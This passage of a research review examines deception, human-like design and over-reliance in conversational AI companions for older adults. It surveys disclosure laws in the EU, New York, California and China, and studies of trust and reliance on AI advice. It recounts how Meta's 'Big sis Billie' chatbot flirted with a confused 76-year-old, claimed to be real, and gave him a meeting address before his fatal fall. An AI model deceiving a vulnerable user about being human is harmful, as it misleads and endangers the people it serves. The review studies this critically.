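Human carers face the same choice. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, note that carers often use misdirection or white lies so that people receive the care they need, and ask whether robots should do so too. A machine is at some disadvantage, because a good carer knows the man, can see from his face when a white lie is making him more anxious, and has to answer to his family for telling it. A companion might repeat "Yes, it's me" every evening, even when he puts on his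 coat to go and find the woman it claims to be.

A familiar voice can help with much less deception, as in one real system. *Granny and the robots* describes a flat that researchers adapted for a man with dementia after consulting his daughter and care workers. If he approached the front door at night, the system played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, it alerted staff. His sleep improved with the whole system in place. He may sometimes have thought that his daughter was in the flat, but she had spoken the words herself and did want him to go back to bed. A synthetic copy of her voice that generated new replies would lack that justification.

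### Thongbue Wongbandue

The most serious known case involving an older user is that of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, describes the case using chat transcripts and interviews with his family. Wongbandue had never regained his mental focus after a stroke in 2017, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

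Wongbandue messaged "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger, a chatbot persona that Meta had based on an earlier character with Kendall Jenner's likeness. Their conversation was only about a thousand words long. Wongbandue told the chatbot he had had a stroke and was confused. It flirted with him, said it had feelings for him beyond "sisterly love" and proposed meeting in person. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

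On the evening of 25 March 2025 he set out to catch a train, although his family had spent the day trying to stop him. He fell near a car park in New Brunswick, injuring his head and neck, and died on 28 March after three days on life support. Meta had labelled the chatbot as AI in small letters under its name and in a notice at the top of the chat, but the first few messages pushed the notice off the screen.

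Wongbandue thought he was writing to a woman, whereas Sparrow and Sparrow describe people who overestimate the feelings of something they know to be a machine. His mistake could fall even under Sorell and Draper's strict definition, by which a robot is deceptive only if its design misleads people into taking it for a real human or animal. That rarely happens with robots, because their bodies show that they are machines. A chatbot on a messaging service has no body, and it appears in the same list as the user's friends. Some of the women in the heart attack study also took a scripted chatbot for a person.

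All of Danaher's kinds of deception appear in the short conversation. The chatbot gave Wongbandue false information about the world (the address), claimed a capacity it lacked (blushing), and concealed what it was by telling him it was real when he asked. Danaher's advice to check a machine's behaviour for consistency would not have helped much, because it assumes the user is able to check.

It is less clear whether anyone at Meta intended this. Horwitz obtained the company's internal standards for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages, and found nothing that barred the chatbots from telling users they were talking to a real person or from proposing to meet them. Current and former employees said the policies reflected an emphasis on increasing engagement. The document does not prove an intention to deceive, because Meta may have failed to forbid this behavior without wanting it.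 But Meta could have foreseen that some users would ask a flirtatious chatbot whether it was real, which is enough for Sharkey and Sharkey to hold the company partly responsible.

Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it allowed chatbots to say that they were real people. It said only that Big sis Billie was not Jenner and did not claim to be her. After Reuters asked questions, Meta removed passages from the standards that had allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children, and said it was revising the document. When the article appeared in August 2025, Meta had not changed the provisions that allowed chatbots to give false information and engage in romantic role play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie was still suggesting dates, in this case to a Reuters reporter.

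Protections only for children would not have helped Wongbandue, since an age check would have confirmed that he was old enough to use the chatbot. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford University says the case shows that adults can be vulnerable too, potentially including anyone who is lonely. He worries that policymakers will rely too much on age checks.

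### What older people and carers say

Wongbandue's wife and daughter did not object to artificial companions in general. His wife could see a case for a chatbot that helped someone out of depression. His daughter accepted that a chatbot might tell people what they wanted to hear, but asked, "why did it have to lie?" She thought he would probably not have gone if the chatbot had not said it was real. Their objection is narrower than Sparrow and Sparrow's because it concerns the chatbot's false statement about what it was, not its apparent warmth.

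Older people have also asked for some of the behaviour that critics call deceptive. Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze (2024), in *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, held workshops with 28 Swedish-speaking people aged 65 and over. Participants wanted a companion robot to express joy when someone became a grandparent and sorrow when someone died, but this does not mean they wanted to believe the robot felt those emotions. They had only watched a two-minute demonstration, so they were describing what they imagined wanting.

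Other older people have expressed more unease. The Ethics Centre's *Can robots solve our aged care crisis* describes a research overview from McMaster University in Canada, which found that older adults preferred a robot that could interact like a real person but saw the relationship with a humanoid robot as "counterfeit, a deception". Someone can prefer a robot that talks naturally because it is easier to use, and still think that friendship with it would be fake.

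People also differ in how much they want to know about an agent. In research by Turkle and colleagues, some older people asked how a robot worked, while others were happy to accept it as it appeared. The second group might include people who already knew enough, did not care or preferred not to spoil the illusion, though only those who preferred the illusion would be choosing something like deception.

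In *A Hybrid Rule- and Large Language Model–Based Embodied Voice Assistant (GRACE)*, Vinay, Uetova and colleagues (2025) tested a small talking robot with 21 German-speaking adults aged 60 and over. The participants each used GRACE for 10 to 15 minutes and found it friendly and supportive, but the reported results don't show whether they felt it misled them. The researchers also interviewed them about ethics, using values from a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI. They reserved those findings, which may provide more direct evidence, for a separate article.

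For *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?* (2011), Day and colleagues interviewed people with dementia about lies by human carers. The interviewees considered a lie acceptable if it was in the person's best interests. It also mattered whether the person would realise they were being lied to. These views support neither a ban on white lies nor a general permission. The study does not show what the interviewees would think of lies from a machine, which may be unable to determine their best interests.

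*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of chatbots that run on language models. Most of the ethical discussion in these studies focused on risks, including deception. Few of the studies connected evidence about how people respond to chatbots with practical design advice.

Sparrow and Sparrow proposed asking older people through a deliberative poll, in which a representative group questions experts on both sides before voting. The organisers would have to offer realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human carer, because almost anyone would prefer a robot to no care at all. Sparrow and Sparrow expected older people to reject most of the proposed uses, although they acknowledged that participants in one nursing home study had been enthusiastic about a robot.

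Such a poll could not properly consult people with advanced dementia, who are among the most likely to be deceived, but it could ask people who are still well what they would want later. A woman of 70 could say whether she would want a machine to correct her, change the subject or play along if she one day mistook it for her sister. Her family and carers would then have her answer to guide them.

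## Whether telling users that it is a machine is enough

Thongbue Wongbandue set out to meet a Meta chatbot even though it was labeled as AI. A label can't help people who miss it or don't believe it. Even if everyone reads it, it can correct only some of what people think and feel about a talking machine.

A label works best against the belief that the agent is a person, because the words "this is an AI system" directly contradict that belief. One clear sentence at the start would probably have corrected the belief for many of the women who thought HeartBot was a person.

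Telling users that an agent is a machine does much less to change the belief that it can feel than the belief that it is human. A man can accept that his companion is a computer program and still wonder whether it misses him. The notice could also include a statement that the program has no feelings, but he might not believe it, and that claim is much harder to verify than "this is not a human".

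The older people who thanked their Echo Dots already knew they were talking to machines. Treating a machine as company is a habit rather than a belief, so there is no false belief for a label to correct.

### The rules in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that talk directly to people so that users are clearly told, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Article 50 duties kept their date when an amending regulation postponed other parts of the Act a few days earlier. The amendment gave companies more time for one of these duties, marking AI-generated content in machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that systems already on the market before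 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Software reads these marks, so they don't help an older person during a conversation.

Article 50 does not mention older people, but the Act's preamble says companies should consider people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include the elderly in this group. Under the guidelines, one prominent notice is enough in most cases, but AI companions and systems that interact with older people should give periodic reminders. A system should also disclose that it is a machine whenever a user asks or seems confused about it, which the chatbot that told Wongbandue it was real did not do.

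Under the guidelines, a company cannot rely on a line in its terms and conditions, the word "assistant", or a statement such as "this system uses LLMs" to tell users that they are talking to a machine. A voice agent needs a spoken statement, not just a tone. But the guidelines exclude simple rule-based replies that do not count as AI, so some scripted chatbots may need no notice even though people can mistake them for a person.

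New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes customer service systems and products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator to tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The full text of the law, in *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day and does not mention age.

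A New York bill of March 2025, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would also have required operators to state in the notice that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law omits this line, although Higley (2026) describes it as part of the law in *Ask the expert*, an interview published by Michigan State University. The line would have been the only part of the notice to address the belief that a machine can feel, but a user could have agreed with it and still believed that the machine had non-human feelings.

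The California Legislature's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to disclose that it is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies give the notice anyway. The law requires reminders every three hours only for users whom the operator knows to be minors. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have required them for everyone.

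California's law does not mention older people, and its test could leave some of them out. If most adults would recognise a chatbot as a machine but a confused man of 85 would not, he might have no right to a notice. The EU has a similar exception for when it is obvious that the chatbot is a machine, but the Commission's guidelines lower the expected level of awareness when users are likely to include older people. They also bar a company from using the exception if vulnerable people, who are less likely to recognise the machine, can use the product.

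China is the only one of the four with a clause specifically for older users. Its Interim Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Five government bodies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, Article 15 requires companies to guide older users in healthy use, display safety risks prominently, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help, and protect their legal rights. Article 6 also encourages companies to expand companionship services for the elderly.

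The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, barred companies from simulating an older user's relatives or other specific people in the user's life. The final text drops that ban and forbids virtual relatives and partners only for minors. The final measures therefore don't stop a company from offering an 80-year-old widow an imitation of her husband, although the company must not aim to make her dependent on the imitation. The draft also told companies to guide older users to name an emergency contact. The final measures extend this requirement to users of every age, and companies must alert the contact if a user's life is in danger or the user faces a serious financial loss.

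Chinese rules require companies to tell every user that they are dealing with AI and not a person. If someone shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must remind them, by a pop-up window or something equally noticeable, that AI generated the content. The company must also remind users of the time they have spent after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the two-hour reminder applies only to people who show signs of dependence, but in the full translation of the rules it applies to anyone.

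| | In force | Notice to adults | Repeated reminders for adults | Older people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless obvious | Expected in riskier cases (guidelines) | In the guidelines |
| New York | 5 November 2025 | At the start, at most once a day | Every three hours | Not mentioned |
| California | 1 January 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled | None | Not mentioned |
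| China | 15 July 2026 | Always | On signs of dependence; about time, every two hours | Article 15 |

The timed reminders suit people who talk for hours without a break. A woman who chats to her companion for 20 minutes every evening would get New York's daily notice but never its three-hour reminder or China's two-hour one, however attached she became.

China's measures come closest to addressing the habit of treating a machine as company, by restricting what the machine does. A service must stop promptly when the user asks to leave, and it may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Companies may not make replacing human contact a goal of the service. Unlike a label, these rules protect users who already know that the companion is a machine.

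### What happens when people find out

Disclosure can greatly change how people behave if they would otherwise have assumed they were dealing with a person. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues had either a voice chatbot or a human worker phone more than 6,200 customers of a financial company with a sales offer. The chatbot sold as well as proficient workers when it did not say it was a machine. When it said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%, and customers found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

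Disclosure also affects emotional support. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported in 2024 that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI. Neither experiment focused on older adults. Both compared people who held different beliefs about who was speaking, so they are weak evidence about users who bought a companion device knowing it was a machine.

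Labels seem less promising for people who already know they are talking to a machine. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants knew that their chatbot was an AI system but, on average, still did not rate it as unconscious. Peters and colleagues found that calling a system conscious made only a modest difference. Saying that a system is not conscious might have a similarly small effect, but they did not test this.

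The growing sadness at goodbyes in Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that knowing a companion is a machine does not reliably prevent attachment either. Oxford's Uehiro blog also expresses doubt that warnings can override people's tendency to see minds in chatbots.

### Whether reminders can hurt

BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator who supports repeated reminders. Bores accepts that people know they are talking to AI, but argues that they start treating it like a human anyway and that a reminder interrupts their growing emotional attachment.

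The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute that telling users they are talking to a machine is enough, in an opinion paper of February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. They cite several studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots they knew were not human. People may even confide in a chatbot *because* it is not human and will not judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder could encourage the attachment it is meant to prevent.

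They also expect reminders to upset some users. People who get comfort from a chatbot can be sad that it isn't a person, and someone with nobody else to talk to may feel lonelier when reminded. They warn that, in the most extreme case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They base this warning on the final message of a young person who died, which is weak evidence about older users.

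Bores, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo all think that most users already know they are talking to a machine, so a reminder can only work by bringing that fact to mind at a particular moment. They disagree about how users will then react. A widow talking about her husband might step back and telephone her sister, or she might feel that her only listener is being taken away. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not oppose all reminders, and think they may do less harm when the conversation is less emotional. Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and they call for research on wording and timing.

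The argument that users already know they are talking to a machine does not apply to people with memory loss who have forgotten it. They learn something new from each reminder, but it may distress them each time. No published experiment appears to have tested disclosure reminders on people with memory loss, or on older adults as a group.

A useful trial would randomly assign older users of a conversational companion to one notice at the start that it is a machine, regular reminders of this, or equally frequent suggestions to take a break. Any interruption might annoy people or shorten their conversations, so researchers could compare the last two groups to see whether being reminded that the companion is not human has an additional effect. They could also measure loneliness and distress separately for people who live alone or have memory problems.

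### ElliQ, a machine that looks like one

A designer can also make an agent recognisable without a notice. ElliQ, the tabletop companion that New York's Office for the Aging gives to older people, has a small, faceless head that swivels and lights up like a desk lamp, next to a tablet screen. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, deliberately avoided a human appearance, and ElliQ refers to itself as a robot and jokes about it. Unlike a pop-up, its shape is visible throughout every conversation and doesn't interrupt anything. A user with memory loss does not have to remember having read a notice. (Ami Chat's cartoon avatar is a weaker signal of the same kind, because a cartoon can also stand for a real person.)

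ElliQ's appearance shows users only that it is a machine, but it speaks in a warm voice and starts conversations, which encourages people to treat it as company. An agent's words can also outweigh its appearance. If ElliQ claimed to have been lonely all night, its lamp-like head would not make the claim less misleading.

Evaluations of ElliQ have concentrated on loneliness. In 2023 the Office for the Aging announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among users, but it was assessing its own programme and did not compare users with similar people who had no robot. Elizabeth Broadbent of the University of Auckland and colleagues reported in 2024 that people used ElliQ often and that most who answered a survey felt less lonely. Their co-authors included Dor Skuler, chief executive of Intuition Robotics, so this evaluation was not independent either. Everyone in both evaluations had the same faceless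 robot, so neither can show whether its appearance affected what people believed about it. To find that out, researchers would have to put the same software and voice into a second body with a human-like face.

The European Commission says that visible mechanical parts make it more obvious that a system is AI, whereas a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal needs a notice. But a device for older people could hardly rely on its looks alone to avoid giving notice in the EU, because the exception for obvious AI systems is narrow under the Commission's guidelines. In New York, ElliQ seems to meet the legal definition of an AI companion, so its users should also be told that they are not communicating with a human.

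People also can't tell from a robot's shape what it records or who can obtain the recordings. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) describes a study in which Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people what should happen to a companion robot, and the secrets and personal data it holds, after its owner dies.

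## Whether human-likeness leads to over-reliance

Older adults may know that an assistant is a machine and still follow its bad advice, for example by taking a pill at the wrong time. Critics of human-like design worry that a warm voice or friendly manner makes such mistakes more likely. They argue that these cues make an agent seem more like a person, which leads people to trust it more and follow its advice even when it is wrong. Researchers have tested how human-like cues affect trust far more often than how they affect what people do with bad advice.

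### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, and *reliance* is an action, such as taking a pill the agent recommends. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect recommendations. Automation researchers call this error misuse, and they call the opposite error, rejecting good advice, disuse (Goodman, 2024, *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*). *Emotional dependence* means needing an agent for company or comfort, and a person can become dependent without ever asking it for advice.

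Suppose that an assistant answers 100 questions for an older woman and gets 20 of them wrong (the numbers are invented).

| | 80 right answers | 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 76 | 16 |
| She rejects | 4 | 4 |

She accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 80%, and rejects 4 of the 80 correct ones, a wrongful rejection rate of 5%. Even if she finds the correct answer every time she rejects a wrong one, she ends up with 76 + 4 = 80 correct answers, the same number as if she had accepted everything.

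Her neighbour accepts all 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Both have accepted 92 answers, and both might rate their trust in the assistant at 4 out of 5. But the neighbour's over-reliance is only 60%, and he can end up with 88 correct answers. Researchers cannot distinguish these users by their trust ratings, so they need to include wrong answers and record what people do with them.

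*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports how often people followed advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. With one interface, they followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the incorrect advice. With a richer interface, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. The richer interface made people more willing to accept advice, whether correct or incorrect, but hardly any better at telling the two apart.

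### From a human-like voice to trust

In the four-generation study by Cohn and colleagues, adding a synthetic voice made the simulated chatbot seem more human-like and led people to rate its answers as slightly more accurate. There was no sign that the effect on accuracy ratings differed by age. The wording was the same with and without the voice, so the voice itself must have raised people's confidence. This could be dangerous if the answers were wrong, but the study did not measure over-reliance because all its answers were correct.

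In their 2024 analysis of the full sample of 2,165 people, Cohn and colleagues found that the voice had no overall effect on how trustworthy the system seemed, how risky people thought a mistake would be, or whether they would check the answers elsewhere. People who rated the system as more human-like found it more trustworthy. Each extra point on the 25-point human-likeness total was associated with about 30% higher odds of a higher trust rating. However, one of the five items in that total is competence, and people have good reason to trust a system they find competent.

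The lack of an effect on overall trustworthiness is also only weak evidence that human-likeness doesn't matter. The voice raised the human-likeness total by only about 0.7 points. Even if the association between human-likeness and trust were entirely causal, a rise of that size would increase the odds of a higher trust rating by only about 20%, an effect the study could have missed.

Generation Z rated the system as less trustworthy than average and Generation X as more trustworthy, while Baby Boomers (aged 58 to 77) did not differ significantly from the average, so trust did not rise steadily with age. Cohn and colleagues also measured "emotional trust" by asking whether the system was honest, unbiased, knowledgeable and acting in the user's best interest. Older participants agreed with more of these statements, but the scale's alpha was only 0.47, so the four answers probably do not reflect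 a single attitude. Agreement that the system was honest rose with age, and Baby Boomers were more likely to call it unbiased, but neither result remained significant after the demographic adjustment.

Baby Boomers also gave the system above-average ratings for human-likeness but below-average ratings for the accuracy of its answers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that human-likeness simply leads to trust. Cohn and colleagues suggest that older people may find a system human-like but remain cautious about information from technology. Because the answers were all correct, this caution led them to underrate their accuracy.

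The generations did not differ in how risky they thought a mistake would be. But older participants were more likely than younger ones to say they would check answers about health and medication elsewhere, and less likely to say so about cooking, travel and careers. Their caution about health seems sensible, since many older people take several medicines and a mistake could harm them. The study did not record whether anyone actually checked.

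People of all ages were less inclined to check answers they considered accurate. A voice that makes wrong answers seem more accurate might therefore indirectly discourage checking, although the study found no direct effect on people's intention to check.

### The same trust but more reliance

Goodman's experiment shows why researchers should measure trust and reliance separately. In it, 77 adults aged 18 to 29 and 73 aged 65 to 78 read about fictional patients and heard synthetic voices recommend emergency care, a medical appointment or treatment at home. They rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to follow each recommendation and, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted each voice.

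The older and younger groups trusted the voices about equally, with averages of 3.25 and 3.16. But the older group was considerably more willing to follow the advice, with an average of 6.07 compared with 5.40.

The voices mattered much less. Goodman adjusted their pitch and speed to make them sound male or female and younger or older. People were most willing to follow the younger male voice (5.92) and least willing to follow the older male voice (5.66). Older participants trusted all four voices about equally. Listeners guessed the ages of the two "older" voices at 43 and 39 on average, so neither sounded elderly. The experiment also had no deliberately machine-like voice, so it cannot show whether a less human-like assistant would have been less persuasive.

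Goodman measured intentions and did not compare right advice with wrong advice, so the older group's greater willingness to follow advice is not evidence of over-reliance. The older group also showed some caution, since they were most willing to follow advice to seek emergency care (6.37) and least willing to follow advice to treat themselves at home (5.59).

### Acting on wrong advice

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of whether making an agent seem more human-like changes what people do with its advice. The 81 participants, most of them recruited through the researchers' own networks, read about a patient's symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. An AI voice then agreed or disagreed with them, and they chose again. The study used two voices, one expressive, with audible breaths and hesitations, and the other flat and mechanical.

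In a study by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. The type of voice made no detectable difference, although participants clearly noticed that one sounded more human. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so they measured reliance but not over-reliance. Their results also show that counting accepted advice can exaggerate an agent's influence, because someone who already believed a wrong diagnosis would have accepted matching advice without changing their mind, though the agreement might have made them more confident.

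*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides the best evidence on wrong answers. The researchers gave 199 adults aged 19 to 78 six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them incorrectly. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the others had a warm one that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web or consult other sources, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

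The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. This may not have led to more mistakes, because each question had four options and people who disagreed with the chatbot could still choose another wrong answer. Accuracy on these questions was not significantly lower with the warm chatbot. Warmth may also have increased agreement with correct answers, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence that warmth causes over-reliance, rather than more agreement in general, is therefore weak, and warmth is only one part of human-likeness.

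Trust had a more consistent effect. People with more trust in chatbots agreed with more of the chatbot's wrong answers and were less likely to open other sources. They also did better when the chatbot was right. Habit seems to have mattered too, since 82 people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none.

Yazan and colleagues did not include age in their main analyses. They found that older participants knew slightly less about chatbots, and that people who knew more did better when the chatbot was wrong. Older people might therefore be at greater risk of over-reliance, but this inference combines two separate correlations and is not evidence that older participants made more mistakes.

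### When automation fails

People can learn to rely less on an inaccurate agent if they find out about its mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance on a language model to match its accuracy within a few rounds when they learned the right answer each time. People rarely get such clear feedback in everyday life. For example, a woman who takes a supplement on a chatbot's advice may never find out whether it worked.

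Older people may also respond less strongly to the failures they do notice. Cohn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people aged 18 to 51 and 65 to 87 rated imaginary journeys in self-driving cars. The two groups reported similar trust overall, but the younger group lowered its ratings more when the technology failed. In another study, adults with an average age of 71 trusted automation more than students did across consumer electronics, banking, transport and health.

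If trust falls less after a failure, a person might be more likely to accept the next mistake. However, both studies asked people to rate imagined situations rather than observing their behavior. A chatbot's mistakes can also be harder to notice than a self-driving car's. A wrong answer about blood pressure can sound exactly like a right one, whereas passengers usually notice if a car brakes for no reason.

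### Older adults and health advice

Many older people already ask chatbots about their health. Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?*, surveyed 574 US adults aged 50 and over, and 63% said they used ChatGPT for medical information. The odds of doing so were more than twice as high among people with inadequate health literacy as among those with adequate literacy. People with inadequate literacy may find ChatGPT's mistakes harder to recognise, but the survey did not include any answers for them to judge. The participants came from an online research platform, so 63% probably overstates use among older people in general. Most people aged 65 and over in Pew's survey did not use chatbots.

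Some older people say they would avoid using a chatbot for medical or financial matters. *Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this from a workshop at a retirement community, where 25 residents, nearly all aged 70 or over, completed surveys. Several wanted to see the chatbot's sources. After the workshop, residents better understood why it gave particular answers, but their general trust in AI did not rise significantly. The group was unusually educated, with 18 of the 25 holding a master's degree or doctorate. Chen and colleagues had also designed the chatbot to answer questions about community life and refuse medical advice, so the study does not show what residents would do with a medical answer.

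*But it sounded confident*, an experiment on medical advice, gives some reason for optimism. People trusted a chatbot's inaccurate advice substantially less than its accurate advice, and age had no significant association with trust. But these results are ratings of trust, and the worked example shows how someone could have moderate trust in an assistant and still accept most of its mistakes.

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, came closer to measuring behaviour by testing whether an AI system could change people's minds. They asked 74 people aged 65 to 83 and 56 people aged 19 to 28 whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five. In one dilemma, this meant diverting a runaway trolley, and in the other, pushing a man off a footbridge. Participants then read ChatGPT's argument against their answer and judged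 the dilemma again.

In the trolley dilemma, 39% of the older adults and 23% of the younger ones reversed their judgement, as did 41% and 32% in the footbridge dilemma. The overall age difference in reversals was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), although the older group's ratings shifted significantly more in the trolley dilemma. Older adults who reversed their judgement in the footbridge dilemma tended to score lower on cognitive tests.

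These dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so changing one's mind was not a mistake. Tamura and colleagues also did not test the same arguments from a human, who might have been just as persuasive. Only 12% of the older group had used a language model before, compared with 84% of the younger group, so unfamiliarity could explain part of the difference. General trust in AI did not predict who changed their mind, but finding the decision difficult did. People may therefore follow an agent because they are unsure of themselves, even if they do not especially trust it.

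| Study | Results on older age | Wrong advice | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues | Yes | None | Rated answers and said whether they would check them |
| Goodman | Yes | Not compared with right advice | Said how likely they were to follow the advice |
| *But it sounded confident* | Age and trust only | Yes | Rated their trust |
| Tamura and colleagues | Yes | No agreed right answer | Judged imaginary dilemmas again |
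| Yazan and colleagues | None on reliance | Half the answers | Chose answers and opened other sources |

No published study appears to have given older adults a known mixture of right and wrong health advice from a language model and recorded which advice they followed. Researchers could do this safely with fictional patients. They could randomly assign older adults to a human-like or machine-like voice, ask for their opinion before giving the advice, and let them check other sources. They could then calculate how often people followed wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejected right advice with each voice, and test whether any effect of the voice on over-reliance came from the agent seeming human or from something else.

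### Whether attributed consciousness matters

A person can over-rely on a machine they consider mindless. Drivers follow satnavs down unsuitable roads without thinking that the satnav is aware of anything. Someone might even trust a machine more because they think it has no feelings, and so cannot get tired, take offence or have a motive to lie.

People seeking advice have more reason to care whether an agent is knowledgeable and competent than whether it can feel. The experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's consciousness from 1 to 100 supports this. Participants who attributed more intelligence to a language model were more likely to take its advice, but those who attributed more consciousness to it were not, and those who thought it more capable of experience were, if anything, less likely to do so. These are correlations among adults in general, and older people may differ.

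Attributed consciousness could still matter when the quality of advice depends on the adviser's motives. If a woman believes her companion agent cares about her, she may assume it recommends a hearing aid for her benefit and not consider that the company might earn a commission. Someone who sees the same agent as a sales program would be more suspicious. Researchers could test this by having an agent recommend products that differ in quality and in how much the seller earns, and asking participants separately whether they think the agent is competent, whether it can feel, and whose interests it serves.

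### Depending on an agent for company

Emotional dependence and over-reliance need different measures because either can occur without the other. A widow who talks to her companion agent every evening might still check everything it says about medicines, and a man who feels no attachment to his chatbot might follow all its advice. Frequent use alone does not show emotional dependence, since people also telephone a friend every day. Better signs would be distress when the agent is unavailable, giving up other contacts for it, or wanting to cut down but being unable to.

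Some evidence suggests that artificial companions benefit older people, but little of it comes from controlled studies of agents that talk. The ElliQ and Echo Dot studies that reported less loneliness had no comparison group. The study of Aibo, a robotic dog, had one, but Aibo doesn't hold conversations, so the result can't show whether talking to a human-like agent helps.

Evidence of dependence in older users is even more limited. The growing sadness at goodbyes in the trial by Kirk and colleagues could be a sign of dependence, but the trial was not specifically about older people. Thongbue Wongbandue's death shows that a chatbot can seriously harm an older user, but his conversation with it was short, so his case is better evidence of deception than of long-term dependence.

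A conversational companion could both relieve loneliness and create dependence. Suppose a man who used to spend five hours a week with friends now spends three hours with them and seven with his companion. He may feel less lonely while the companion works, but be worse off than before if the company closes the service. If researchers measured only his loneliness while the service was running, they would find the benefit but not this risk.

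A longer trial could measure whether users become lonelier without a companion and whether they lose human contact while using it. Researchers would offer a companion to a random subset of older people who want one and record how often all participants see friends and family over several months. With the users' agreement, they would then withdraw the companion for two weeks while offering other support. If users became lonelier than the comparison group during the break, or had lost human contact that did not return, the companion would have had drawbacks as well as its earlier benefits.
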